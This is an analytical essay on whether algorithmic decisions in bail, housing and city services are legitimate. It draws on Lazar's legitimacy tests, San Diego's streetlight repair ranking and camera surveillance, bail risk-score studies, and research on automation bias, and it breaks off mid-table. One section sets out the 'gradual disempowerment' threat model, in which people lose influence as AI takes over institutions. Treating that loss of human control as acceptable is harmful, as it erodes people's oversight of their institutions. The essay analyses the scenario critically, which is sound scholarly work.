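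In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that power over other people has to pass three tests, which concern what the power is for, how its holder uses it, and who holds it. A bail program that detained exactly the right people would pass only the first test.

Lazar explains why with an imaginary ruler, A, who governs B, C and D. Even if A makes good decisions, the others still risk bad treatment tomorrow if no rules bind A. If they cannot hold A to account, they are not A's equals, and the group does not govern itself. To satisfy the second test, A must act within fixed limits, apply public rules consistently and let people contest decisions. To satisfy the third, A needs authority from the community, which Lazar thinks must come through democratic procedures. He argues that Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what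 users may post, fails the third test. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures careful, but it has power only because Facebook decided to create it.

Voters cannot meaningfully authorise a system if they have no way to tell whether officials are using it properly. Lazar therefore argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that those who use power owe explanations to the whole political community. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation belongs to the person a decision affects, so it can be met without giving the public the explanation Lazar says it is owed. For example, Eric Loomis might have learned enough about his own sentence while the people of Wisconsin still had no way to check how COMPAS weighed everyone else's answers.

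Lazar also uses COMPAS to show how small effects add up. Before such tools existed, nobody could influence bail decisions in many parts of the United States at once except through legislation or the courts. The head of Northpointe could do it by telling engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another. If such a change altered one decision in 200, a judge who heard 400 cases a year would probably not notice the two that came out differently. Across 100,000 cases, it would affect 500 people without voters having had a say.

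This is the best reason in the debate to look beyond single decisions, because a review of any one of the 500 might find nothing wrong. There is also some hope of reform, because a company controls its software and can change it quickly, while customs and markets are hard to reform because nobody controls them. The public at least knows whom to hold responsible for the software.

Lazar's 2024 lecture is mainly about "algorithmic intermediaries", software that carries and shapes people's dealings with one another, such as social networks and search engines. He says that tools which help judges decide on bail are not intermediaries, but that programs which recognise faces or objects in CCTV footage are. A street lamp with a timer would presumably not count as an intermediary, though one with a camera and recognition software would. The lecture therefore does not separate bail from street lighting.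 His three tests apply more widely, since he thinks all power is subject to them.

Critics of automation often use the word *legitimacy* loosely. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that many of them call automated decisions illegitimate without drawing on political philosophers' work on the concept. This criticism applies less to Lazar than to most, because he defines his terms and derives his tests from liberty, equality and collective self-government.

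A harder question for Lazar is how much authorisation the third test requires. If a county board's vote to buy a bail tool is enough, most public systems pass, including harsh ones. If voters must understand and approve each tool, hardly any public decision passes, whether or not a computer is involved. The test works best against private companies that acquire public power without any vote. It is less clear how it applies to landlords, because Lazar makes an exception for choices that are rightly one person's own, and a landlord might claim that choosing a tenant is such a choice. That claim is weaker when one screening company's score influences thousands of landlords.

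### Losing influence without a breakthrough

Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar argument to society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and government even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system were hostile.

Governments need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need them as staff and customers. This gives people influence beyond their votes, since an institution that treats them badly enough will stop working. As AI takes over more of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. Changes in one area can then speed up changes in another. For instance, a company that earns more by replacing staff can spend more on lobbying for laws that make replacement easier. Each employer may have a sensible reason to automate,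 and one that refuses may lose business to its competitors.

The same mechanism could work inside a single public office. Suppose a city secretly orders its staff to reject benefit claims that the law requires it to pay. Caseworkers can refuse, strike or tell a journalist. If a program handles the claims, the order needs the cooperation of only a few people. Relying on caseworkers protected claimants even though nobody had designed the system to do so, and a comparison of error rates would not show the loss of that protection.

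*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which AI gradually weakens economic and political systems until they are likely to collapse. It points out that such accounts assume, sometimes without stating it, that AI progresses without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption matters because a slow process gives people time to respond. Voters who saw their influence shrinking could demand that governments tax automated work or keep people in certain posts. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that competition makes each response costly, and they say that prevention would take international coordination, regulation and much more research.

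Their paper presents an argument about incentives and does not measure how much influence people have already lost. It does little to help a city council decide whether a new lighting system is part of the process the paper describes. The example of a city where street lamps became controversial is more useful for that.

### Which lamp San Diego repairs first

By April 2022, about 5,000 of San Diego's street lamps were broken, out of at least 65,000. The city had money for 18 repair workers but employed only eight, and an average repair took ten months. According to Route Fifty's *A City Turns to an Algorithm to Prioritize Streetlight Repairs*, crews had mostly repaired lamps in the order people reported them, which sent them back and forth across the city. For about two months, the city had instead been using a program that ranked every broken lamp.

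The program combined about ten datasets, including data on residential density, nearby schools and parks, traffic collisions and existing work orders. Staff weighted each factor, including equity, and also favoured lamps close to other broken ones. An invented example with three factors, each scored from 0 to 10, shows how much the weights matter.

| | Lamp at a dangerous junction | Lamp in a neglected district |
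|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 8 | 3 |
| Equity | 2 | 9 |
| Other broken lamps nearby | 5 | 5 |
| **Total with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%** | **5.6** | **5.2** |
| **Total with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%** | **5.0** | **5.8** |

Moving ten percentage points of weight from collisions to equity reverses the order. Nobody can calculate the right weights, because the choice depends on how a city should compare the risk of a crash with years of poor service. The city's chief innovation officer, Kirby Brady, acknowledged that the weights affect the outcome and said her team would keep refining them.

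The old method also favoured some residents, though less visibly. Repairing lamps in the order they are reported helps neighbourhoods whose residents know how to report a fault and expect the city to act. The program made the choice explicit, so residents could in principle argue about it. The city posted the code online and planned to publish its map of the lamps awaiting repair. Route Fifty reported that repair crews liked the new system, but it was too early to tell whether repairs had become faster.

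### Cameras on the lamps

A separate San Diego programme caused far more conflict. In 2017 the city announced a partnership with General Electric to install lamps with sensors and cameras, alongside a switch to efficient LED lighting. The city said the sensors' data would help with parking, traffic and public safety. There were 4,200 of the sensors by late 2019, according to *San Diego Smart City Sensors Causing Controversy* (Fink, 2019).

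Police began using the video in 2018. The magazine Failed Architecture reports, in an essay openly hostile to the technology, that they did not tell the public for months. Guidelines limited use of the footage to violent incidents that caused serious injury or death. But in the summer of 2020, police used it more than 35 times within two weeks to identify and prosecute Black Lives Matter protesters. In *Streetlights as Spyware*, an opinion piece that calls for tighter rules, Silberman (2023) acknowledges that police called the cameras a "game-changer" for finding suspects.

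The city also had less control over the data than residents might have expected. In 2019, reports emerged that it had given GE unrestricted rights to the sensor data, and some council members wanted to pause installation until they knew what GE might sell. San Diegans for Open Government sued for public access to the data. The system later passed to another company, Ubicquia. Failed Architecture reports that during contract negotiations in early 2020, the temperature and air-quality sensors were turned off while the cameras stayed on. By then the equipment served the police more than the environmental aims that had helped to justify it.

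The police at first wrote their own rules for using the footage. After residents protested, the city council passed an ordinance in 2022 that requires public reports and a council vote before a city department adopts surveillance technology. In August 2023 the council used this new power to approve up to 500 streetlight cameras with licence-plate readers, although the city's privacy board had advised against them. That vote does not show how police use the cameras in 2026. The ordinance also requires yearly reports, which give the council a chance each year to reconsider the cameras.

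### What made the lamps controversial

San Diego's two programmes differ from a plain timer in four ways.

| | Plain timer | Repair ranking | Lamps with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allocation between neighbourhoods** | None, if every district has the same schedule | Decides who waits longest for a repair | Decides which streets the city records |
| **Data about people** | None | About areas, not individuals | Video of anyone who walks past |
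| **Reuse for policing** | Nothing worth reusing | Little obvious use | Police used the footage from 2018 |
| **Dependence on a supplier** | Slight, since the city can buy another timer | Some, since city staff write the code but rent storage and computing power | Heavy, since GE reportedly had unrestricted rights to the data |

The repair ranking only allocates repairs. That makes it a proper subject for political argument, but it hardly threatens anyone's agency as long as residents can see the weights and press the council to change them. The camera programme is more serious because it collects data about people, so residents can no longer walk down a street without leaving a record. Depending on a supplier makes mistakes harder to undo, because a council can end a contract but may not be able to recover data that the company already has the right to keep.

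The greatest difficulty with judging systems one at a time is that they can be reused for other purposes. A council that approves lamps to save electricity may not be thinking about police work. Silberman found an example in Washington, D.C., where an advisory panel of residents met for about a year to discuss new streetlights. Its published minutes deal almost entirely with lighting. When a member asked how the lamps might affect policing, a police captain answered that cameras and plate readers work better under LEDs. Silberman adds that cities usually have to consult the public before they replace streetlights, when the system is still harmless, but most have no law requiring them to tell residents when they add cameras later.

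Reuse can even allow footage from a streetlight camera to affect whether someone is jailed. The hypothetical 22-year-old in New Jersey received three of his seven points for new arrest because he had another charge pending. If police had based that charge on streetlight footage, the footage would have contributed to his bail recommendation, although neither the engineer who installed the camera nor the judge would have decided that it should.

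### The case for leaving most systems alone

Many respondents to Anderson and Rainie's Pew canvass pointed out that people have always lived under decisions by institutions they did not control. Few citizens could explain how their city sets its water charges or times its traffic lights, and most would not call this a loss of self-government. Danaher accepts that people already rely on experts in this way, but he regards it as a compromise to improve on where possible and fears that large datasets will widen the gap between experts and everyone else. Adam Nagy, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the canvass that the real risk is any system, automated or not, that is unaccountable and does not monitor its effects on people's rights. He also thought that well-supervised algorithms could make decisions less arbitrary. By his reasoning, San Diego's cameras need the kind of oversight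 a city should have over its police anyway.

A council can also change its mind. If residents complain about a lighting schedule, an engineer can alter it the same afternoon. San Diego's residents forced the city to adopt rules for its cameras within a few years of discovering how police used them. The city then got more cameras, but this doesn't prove that residents had lost control, because elected councillors made the decision in public and voters could remove them for it. A critic can answer that the rules came only after police had used the footage against protesters, and that they depended on somebody finding out.

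The most damaging reply is that the objection may apply too widely. If every automated system takes away a little public control, the timer is a threat as well as the camera, and a council has no reason to examine one more closely than the other. A city with 300 automated systems cannot hold a public debate about each of them, and councillors who tried would have less time for the few that matter.

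Defenders can avoid this result by using the four features to decide when a system needs public approval. A plain timer would need no approval until somebody proposed to add a camera, share its data with the police or give a company rights over what it records. This rule still draws a line between systems, but a system can cross that line long after a city installs it, so one approval at the start is not enough.

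Such a rule would not fully answer Danaher or Kulveit and colleagues, who fear that the public could lose control through systems that a council had properly approved one by one. To notice this loss, a council would have to consider its systems together, perhaps by asking each year which ones it could still switch off and who would know how to do the work without them.

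## What the evidence shows about human and algorithmic decisions

A court deciding whether to hand bail decisions to software, or to take them back, needs to know whether people or programs make better decisions. Researchers have studied this much more closely for bail than for housing, partly because courts record who missed a hearing and whom police arrested again. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the research on judges and software, separates three questions: how well a score predicts, how its predictions compare with people's, and how it changes the decisions of judges who see it. A score could predict better than most judges and still not improve decisions, because judges ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases.

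### The outcomes nobody sees

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether he would have turned up for court. The judge's decisions therefore determine which outcomes researchers can observe, which statisticians call the *selective labels problem*.

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and jails 200. Of those she releases, 120 miss court. A program would also release 800, but it would jail 100 of the people she released and release 100 of those she jailed.

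| | Defendants | Miss court if released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and program both release | 700 | 80 |
| Judge releases, program would jail | 100 | 40 |
| Judge jails, program would release | 100 | Unknown |
| Judge and program both jail | 100 | Unknown, but the same for both |

Under the program, 80 people in the first row and an unknown number in the third would miss court. If that unknown number is 20, the program results in 100 missed hearings, which is better than the judge's 120, but if it is 70, the total rises to 150, which is worse.

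A researcher could estimate the missing number from released defendants with similar records. But the judge may have jailed those 100 people for reasons that are not in the records. One of them might have told her that he did not intend to come back. The estimate would then make the program look better than it is.

### New York's simulated gains

The best-known attempt to solve this problem is a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who used about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. They trained a machine-learning program to predict who would miss court, then simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to jail.

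The court's way of assigning cases gives lenient and stricter judges similar defendants, so the researchers could compare their decisions. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 people and stricter judges release 80. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can remove the ten whom the program rates as riskiest and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the stricter judges released. By this method, stricter judges could have prevented as many missed hearings as they did while jailing only 48% as many additional people.

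Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated a program that ranked every defendant from scratch. It could have cut missed hearings by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more missed hearings. People usually quote these figures, which are the top of a range. Under the worst assumption, that every jailed defendant would have missed court, the reductions would be 14.4% and 18.5%. Even these would be large for a city that jails thousands of people before trial.

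This is partly because judges released about half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court. In the simulations, the program could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also narrowing racial disparities in jailing.

No court used the program, however, so the study cannot show how judges would have responded to it. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a US Justice Department digest of the study, notes that the researchers also simplified the decision by considering only release or detention. They left out whether to set bail and the amount, which was what mattered for Keith White.

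A judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing a different aim. She might release a risky defendant because he cares for young children, or jail an apparently safe one because of something she heard in court. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) re-examined the New York data to test for this, using a method by the economist Ashesh Rambachan. The researchers start by assuming that the judge predicts accurately and acts on her own preferences, perhaps with information they lack, and then look for choices inconsistent with that assumption. For example, a judge might release people in one group who often miss court but jail people in another group who could not have missed court as often, judging by the cases of more lenient judges. If she has no reason to treat a missed hearing differently in the two groups, she has misjudged the risk.

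Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes of this kind, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* The true share could be higher, because a judge who predicts poorly still passes the test if some set of preferences could explain her choices. The estimate is stronger evidence of human error than the simulation because it does not count every disagreement with the program as a mistake.

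In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave online volunteers a few facts about defendants from Florida and found that they predicted reoffending about as well as the COMPAS software. Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result with the same data, but algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when volunteers did not learn after each answer whether they had been right. Judges are closer to this situation, since they seldom get prompt and complete feedback on the people they release and never learn whether the people they jail would have reoffended if released.

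### What happened when courts used scores

Kentucky tried on a large scale what the New York researchers had only simulated. From 2011, a state law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without payment unless the judge had a reason not to. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. She compared results for the whole system over time, so she did not need to know what any jailed person would have done if released.

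Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed hearings and new crimes increased a little. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional differences in trends. Her method is weaker than an experiment because other things in Kentucky changed during those years, but a gain as large as the one in the New York simulation would have been easy to detect.

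Something similar happened at sentencing in Virginia, where Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a score meant to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Judges responded to it selectively. For example, they were often lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk largely because of their age. Stevenson and Doleac found no solid evidence that the score reduced either imprisonment or reoffending. The judges' leniency may have been a mistake by the tool's standards, but it could also have been a sound moral judgement, since many people think youth makes an offender less blameworthy.

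Judges may also read the same information differently depending on whom it describes. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* reports an experiment by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues in which 340 judges read an invented case about a relatively affluent or poor defendant, with or without a risk estimate. Seeing the estimate lowered the chance of incarceration for the affluent defendant from 59.5% to 44.4%, and raised it for the poor one from 45.8% to 61.2%. One possible reason is that judges saw poverty as an excuse for the crime when they had no risk estimate, but as a sign of danger when they had one. The case was imaginary, so the size of the effect in real courts is uncertain.

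*What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) describes research by the Data Collaborative for Justice on New York City, which now gives judges a release recommendation. The research found that judges still don't generally follow it and are not consistent across races. Dyevre concludes from the wider literature that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions.

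### Judges who overrule the score

The small effects are not a problem if judges usually have good reasons for ignoring scores. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether they do, using a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool. The law there tells judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, so it is fairer to assess the judges' decisions on that risk alone.

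A judge may overrule a score because she wants to release more people, which is a policy choice, or because she thinks the score is wrong about a particular person. Angelova and colleagues separated these two reasons by holding each judge's release rate fixed. For a judge who released 75 of every 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct of those 75 with the expected misconduct of the 75 with the lowest scores. To estimate how the low-scoring defendants she jailed would have behaved, they looked at similar defendants whose cases went, more or less at random, to more lenient judges, and extended the trend to a judge who releases everyone.

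On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. But the other 10% of judges were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. The results were similar when the researchers used other methods to fill in the missing outcomes and when they counted only missed hearings or only new crimes.

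The better judges overruled the tool about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They seem to have made better use of information the tool could not record. In a survey, they gave much more weight than the weaker judges to mental health, drug use and money, and much less to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. They became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial.

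This is the best evidence that human judgement can add something a score lacks, but it also shows that most judges in one city did not add it. A court could not easily identify in advance the judges who did, because they resembled their colleagues in experience, politics and demographics, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to attend to useful facts, such as what a defendant can afford to pay. Massachusetts has required judges to consider this since 2017, and Shang reports that the number of white people in pretrial detention then fell by 40% and the number of Black people by only 3.1%. Telling judges to use a relevant fact evidently does not ensure that everyone benefits.

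Good information can also fail to help if the person who has it wants something different from the institution. Xu (2024) shows this with a mathematical model in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*. Suppose a county wants to supervise anyone with more than a 20% chance of missing court, but a judge who dislikes supervision orders it only above 50%. A program estimates a defendant's risk at 30%. After talking to him, the judge will revise this to either 10% or 40%. She won't order supervision in either case, so what she learns doesn't affect her decision, and the county would do better to supervise him based on the program's estimate. If the conversation could instead move her estimate to 10% or 60%, she would do what the county wants each time, and it should let her decide. Keeping a human in charge therefore helps only if what she learns can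 outweigh the difference in aims. Xu's result is a theorem about an idealised case, but it fits the pattern in which the same arrangement works with some judges and fails with others.

### The trial in Dane County

Courts rarely allow experiments on bail, but Dane County, Wisconsin, agreed to one with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner who set bail saw the PSA scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. The commissioner chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant leave without paying.

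*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest, for instance, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner could see the score and 58% when the score was hidden. Most of the difference was cash bail of $500 or less. But new criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

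Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, since people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones. This comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail, so it also has a selective labels problem. The other explanation is that bail itself hardly affected behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would have behaved differently under a different bail decision. If so, even a perfect judge with a perfect score could have achieved little by choosing between these two options, although the choice would still have mattered to a defendant who had to find $500.

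In a separate analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the commissioner, whom they call the judge, made fewer mistakes with the score. They used interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial.

| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
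| Both choose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the PSA recommends cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge chooses cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the score raised agreement from about 70% to about 75%. When the two disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was usually the harsher one.

Randomisation lets researchers work around the missing outcomes. The two halves of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without payment, even though nobody knows that share. Suppose each half has 1,000 people. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 people who stay out of trouble. With it, the judge gives them to 590. Ten more people who would have stayed out of trouble must then have got cash bail, so the score has caused ten more unnecessary bail orders. Researchers can calculate this change without knowing how many unnecessary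 orders there were to begin with.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake the judge could make: requiring cash bail from people who did not need it, or giving signature bonds to people whom police then arrested again. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier paper on the same trial by Imai, Jiang and colleagues, found little effect overall, but hints that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with risky men.

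No defendant in the trial had bail set by the PSA score alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still calculate the best and worst results that this might have produced. Where the judge gave a signature bond, the outcome is known whatever the PSA recommended. Where the judge chose cash bail and the PSA did not, they allowed for every possible outcome. Even so, following the PSA automatically would have produced substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judges' decisions did, especially for non-white defendants and men.

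Whether this makes the judge better depends on how bad each mistake is. The data clearly favour the judge if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who is then arrested again. At the lower ratios the researchers tested, neither the judge nor the PSA is clearly better. The threshold is much lower for violent crime, at 0.35 in a preprint of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), presumably because police arrested only about 5% of the defendants for a new violent crime, so most cash bail would not have prevented one.

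### Why the results conflict

In New York and the mid-Atlantic city, a program would have done better than most judges, while in Dane County the PSA score would have done worse than the judge. Some of this contrast may reflect real differences between the places and the tools. Kleinberg and colleagues trained their program on a very large number of local cases, whereas the PSA uses the same simple points table everywhere.

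The studies also measured different things. Kleinberg and colleagues and Angelova and colleagues kept the number of people released the same, so they tested how well judges and programs rank defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA together with the county's table for converting scores into recommendations. A harsh table would produce many unnecessary bail orders even if the PSA ranked people perfectly. Their result is therefore partly a criticism of a policy that people in Dane County chose and could have changed.

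A county using this research should therefore consider how well software ranks defendants separately from whether it helps judges. There is fairly good evidence that software can rank defendants better than a typical judge, at least with plenty of local data, but the evidence that giving judges a score improves outcomes for defendants or the public is weak. The only randomised trial described here found no benefit.

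### A language model as the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, to make the Dane County decisions. They told it to act as a judge, gave it twelve facts about each person and asked it to choose release or cash bail and give reasons. Its decisions were harsher than the human judge's in every group they examined. It would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail, but would not have released significantly fewer people who went on to be arrested.

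Developers have since released far more capable models, so this result is weak evidence of how a current one would do. But any model given this test would receive only the same twelve facts, while the judge also hears from the lawyers and sees the defendant. It would also have the same instructions to set bail if the risks were "too high", with no definition of how high that was, so the tested model's harshness may reflect a guess about what the county wanted. A fairer test would give the model the full hearing transcript and a stated policy.

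GPT-4o followed precedent more faithfully than federal judges in an experiment that tested how they applied the law, not how well they predicted behavior. A model can apply the law consistently and still be bad at predicting who will come back to court. Bail decisions require both abilities, so a good result on one test is not a reason to trust the model with the whole decision.

### The evidence on housing

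Much less is publicly known about how accurate tenant scores are. The companies that sell them rarely publish tests that outsiders can check, and the claims they do make are hard to interpret. TransUnion, for instance, advertises that its ResidentScore predicts evictions 15% better than an ordinary credit score. Even if that is right, it does not show how many reliable tenants a landlord would turn away by using the score. Landlords also decide whom to evict, and they may treat two tenants who owe the same rent differently.

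Landlords' decisions also have the selective labels problem, since nobody sees whether a rejected applicant would have paid. The problem is harder to solve for landlords than for courts because applicants choose where to apply. A lenient landlord may attract people others have already refused, so comparing lenient and strict landlords does not work as it does with judges. Researchers would have a better chance of solving the problem in subsidised buildings that pick tenants by lottery.

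Many scores and screening rules use criminal records, and there is some independent evidence on how well those records predict problems with a tenancy. In *Success in Housing* (2019), Cael Warren of Wilder Research studied about 10,500 households in housing run by four Minnesota providers. Eleven of fifteen types of offence had no statistically significant effect on whether a tenancy went badly, and the effect of the others weakened with time. The providers had already accepted these tenants, who often had support services, so the results may not hold for an ordinary landlord. They still give a reason to doubt any score that counts an old, minor conviction heavily against an applicant.

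Outside researchers have scrutinized tools that rank homeless people more closely. Molly Brown and colleagues examined the VI-SPDAT questionnaire in a Midwestern county in 2018. They found that the same person could get quite different scores from different interviews, which makes a person's place in the queue depend partly on who asks the questions and when. The score also did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services, whereas the type of housing people received did.

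Allegheny County replaced the VI-SPDAT with a statistical model that was meant to do better. Lingwei Cheng and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the model, studied the results. Unlike the old scores, the new ones were similar across racial groups, and staff decisions followed them more closely. But white applicants still received housing at higher rates, so, as in Kentucky, the change in scores did not produce a matching change in outcomes. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap in housing rates partly to the separate questionnaire for people with too few records, and partly to eligibility rules such as those on veteran status.

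Even an accurate model of this kind would have the same weakness as the hip-replacement predictions, because it estimates who will suffer most without a home rather than who would benefit most from getting one.

### What accuracy can settle

These studies are most relevant to the argument from stakes, that human review of a grave decision is worthwhile if it corrects enough mistakes. In the mid-Atlantic city, overrides added mistakes on average, so the argument would support following the algorithm there, or at least letting only the best judges override it. In Dane County, it would support keeping the judge and perhaps dropping the score. The seriousness of jail does not by itself determine whether human review is worthwhile, so each court would have to test its own judges and tool.

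Huq argues for a right to a good decision rather than a human one. The evidence from New York gives this argument some support, but only for a program that a court has shown to be better. The mid-Atlantic results also provide the comparison with judges that Rubel and colleagues left out, and this comparison weakens a defendant's objection to a flawed score.

Accuracy cannot determine how many unnecessary bail orders are worth one prevented crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave that ratio open, and a victim and a defendant could reasonably set it differently. Accuracy also cannot determine who should have power over defendants, which is the question Lazar raises.

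It is doubtful that the idea of an error rate applies to punishment. A bail prediction eventually proves right or wrong, at least for people who are released, but no later event could show whether Eric Loomis deserved six years in confinement. A program that predicts reoffending better therefore does not refute the belief that punishment needs a human judge, because that belief is about who may condemn a person and answer for it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a talk on the Dane County research, Imai (2025) similarly allows that people may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable" even when human decisions are not the best available.

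Research can estimate the harm that results from preferring human judgement. If the mid-Atlantic figures held elsewhere, letting judges overrule the algorithm would lead to about 24 more missed hearings or new arrests for every 1,000 defendants released. A defender of human judgement can consider this acceptable, but would have to justify it to the victims as well.

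## Whether a human reviewer keeps control

The judges in the bail studies often overruled the software, and most of them did so badly. In a benefits office, the danger may instead be that an official signs whatever the program produces. Laws and ethical codes nonetheless usually address automation by requiring a person in the process. If a program had set Keith White's bail at $7,500 and a magistrate had signed the order without opening the file, the magistrate would have made the decision only formally.

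### What the policies ask of people

Green collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about criminal risk scores and a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County. He grouped them by the role they give officials.

| What the policy does | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
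| Restricts decisions based "solely" on automation | 20 | GDPR, Article 22 | A token signature may be enough to avoid the rule |
| Stresses that officials keep their discretion | 14 | New Jersey's assurance that the PSA does not replace judges' discretion | Officials tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful" precisely |

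He found the documents through his own searches, so the counts show what drafters tend to write, not how common each rule is worldwide. In Europe, the SCHUFA judgment has since made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a token human signature to a decision.

The documents that call for meaningful input suggest that a reviewer should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh other information. Green compares each of these abilities with the research. Judges can already overrule algorithms, but this power has not reliably improved their decisions. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and in one experiment people who could see a model's workings became worse at noticing its mistakes. The habit of deferring to a machine, which psychologists call *automation bias*, persists after training and after explicit instructions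 to verify the output. London police who checked a live facial recognition system's matches judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

He argues that these failures have a structural cause. An agency usually buys software because it expects the software to predict better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check the predictions. Judging whether someone else's forecast is right can be harder than making one's own.

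One of the studies he cites found evidence to the contrary. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that when a technical fault gave Allegheny County's child-welfare workers some wrong risk scores, the workers were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. The workers also had the caller's allegations and the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. This suggests that reviewers do better when they have information the program lacks. The best judges in the mid-Atlantic city also seem to have had such information.

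### Newer experiments on deference

Green published his survey before chatbots became common. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people defer to newer systems at least as readily.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates for interviews, with and without recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without the AI, people chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, people followed them up to about 90% of the time. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

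Training may not solve the problem either. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI. One group saw correct suggestions from a language model, while the other saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and about 73% in the second, although every doctor was free to ignore the model. The sample was small, but the doctors were experts working in their own field.

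Extra work can also discourage people from disagreeing with a computer. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. Those who had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) studied 1,372 people who answered reasoning puzzles with an optional chatbot. The researchers secretly set the chatbot to give right answers to some puzzles and wrong answers to others. In their first experiment, compared with accuracy without the chatbot, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people and giving them feedback improved their performance, but their accuracy still depended on whether the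 chatbot was right.

On those figures, using the chatbot would raise a person's average score as long as the chatbot was right more than about three-eighths of the time. Deferring to a fairly good program can therefore be sensible. But an agency employs a reviewer to catch the program's errors, and when the chatbot was wrong, people in this experiment did worse than they would have alone.

None of these experiments involved a reviewer who had met the person concerned or who would have to defend the decision later. A good benefits officer might do better than the participants, but an agency that relies on this should have evidence that its officers do.

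### People who only appear to decide

Some reviewers cannot change the result even if they notice a mistake. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes real human influence over particular cases from the appearance of it. The paper counts a person as "in the loop" only if she has some meaningful discretion over the individual case, so the engineer who designed the system does not qualify.

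| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
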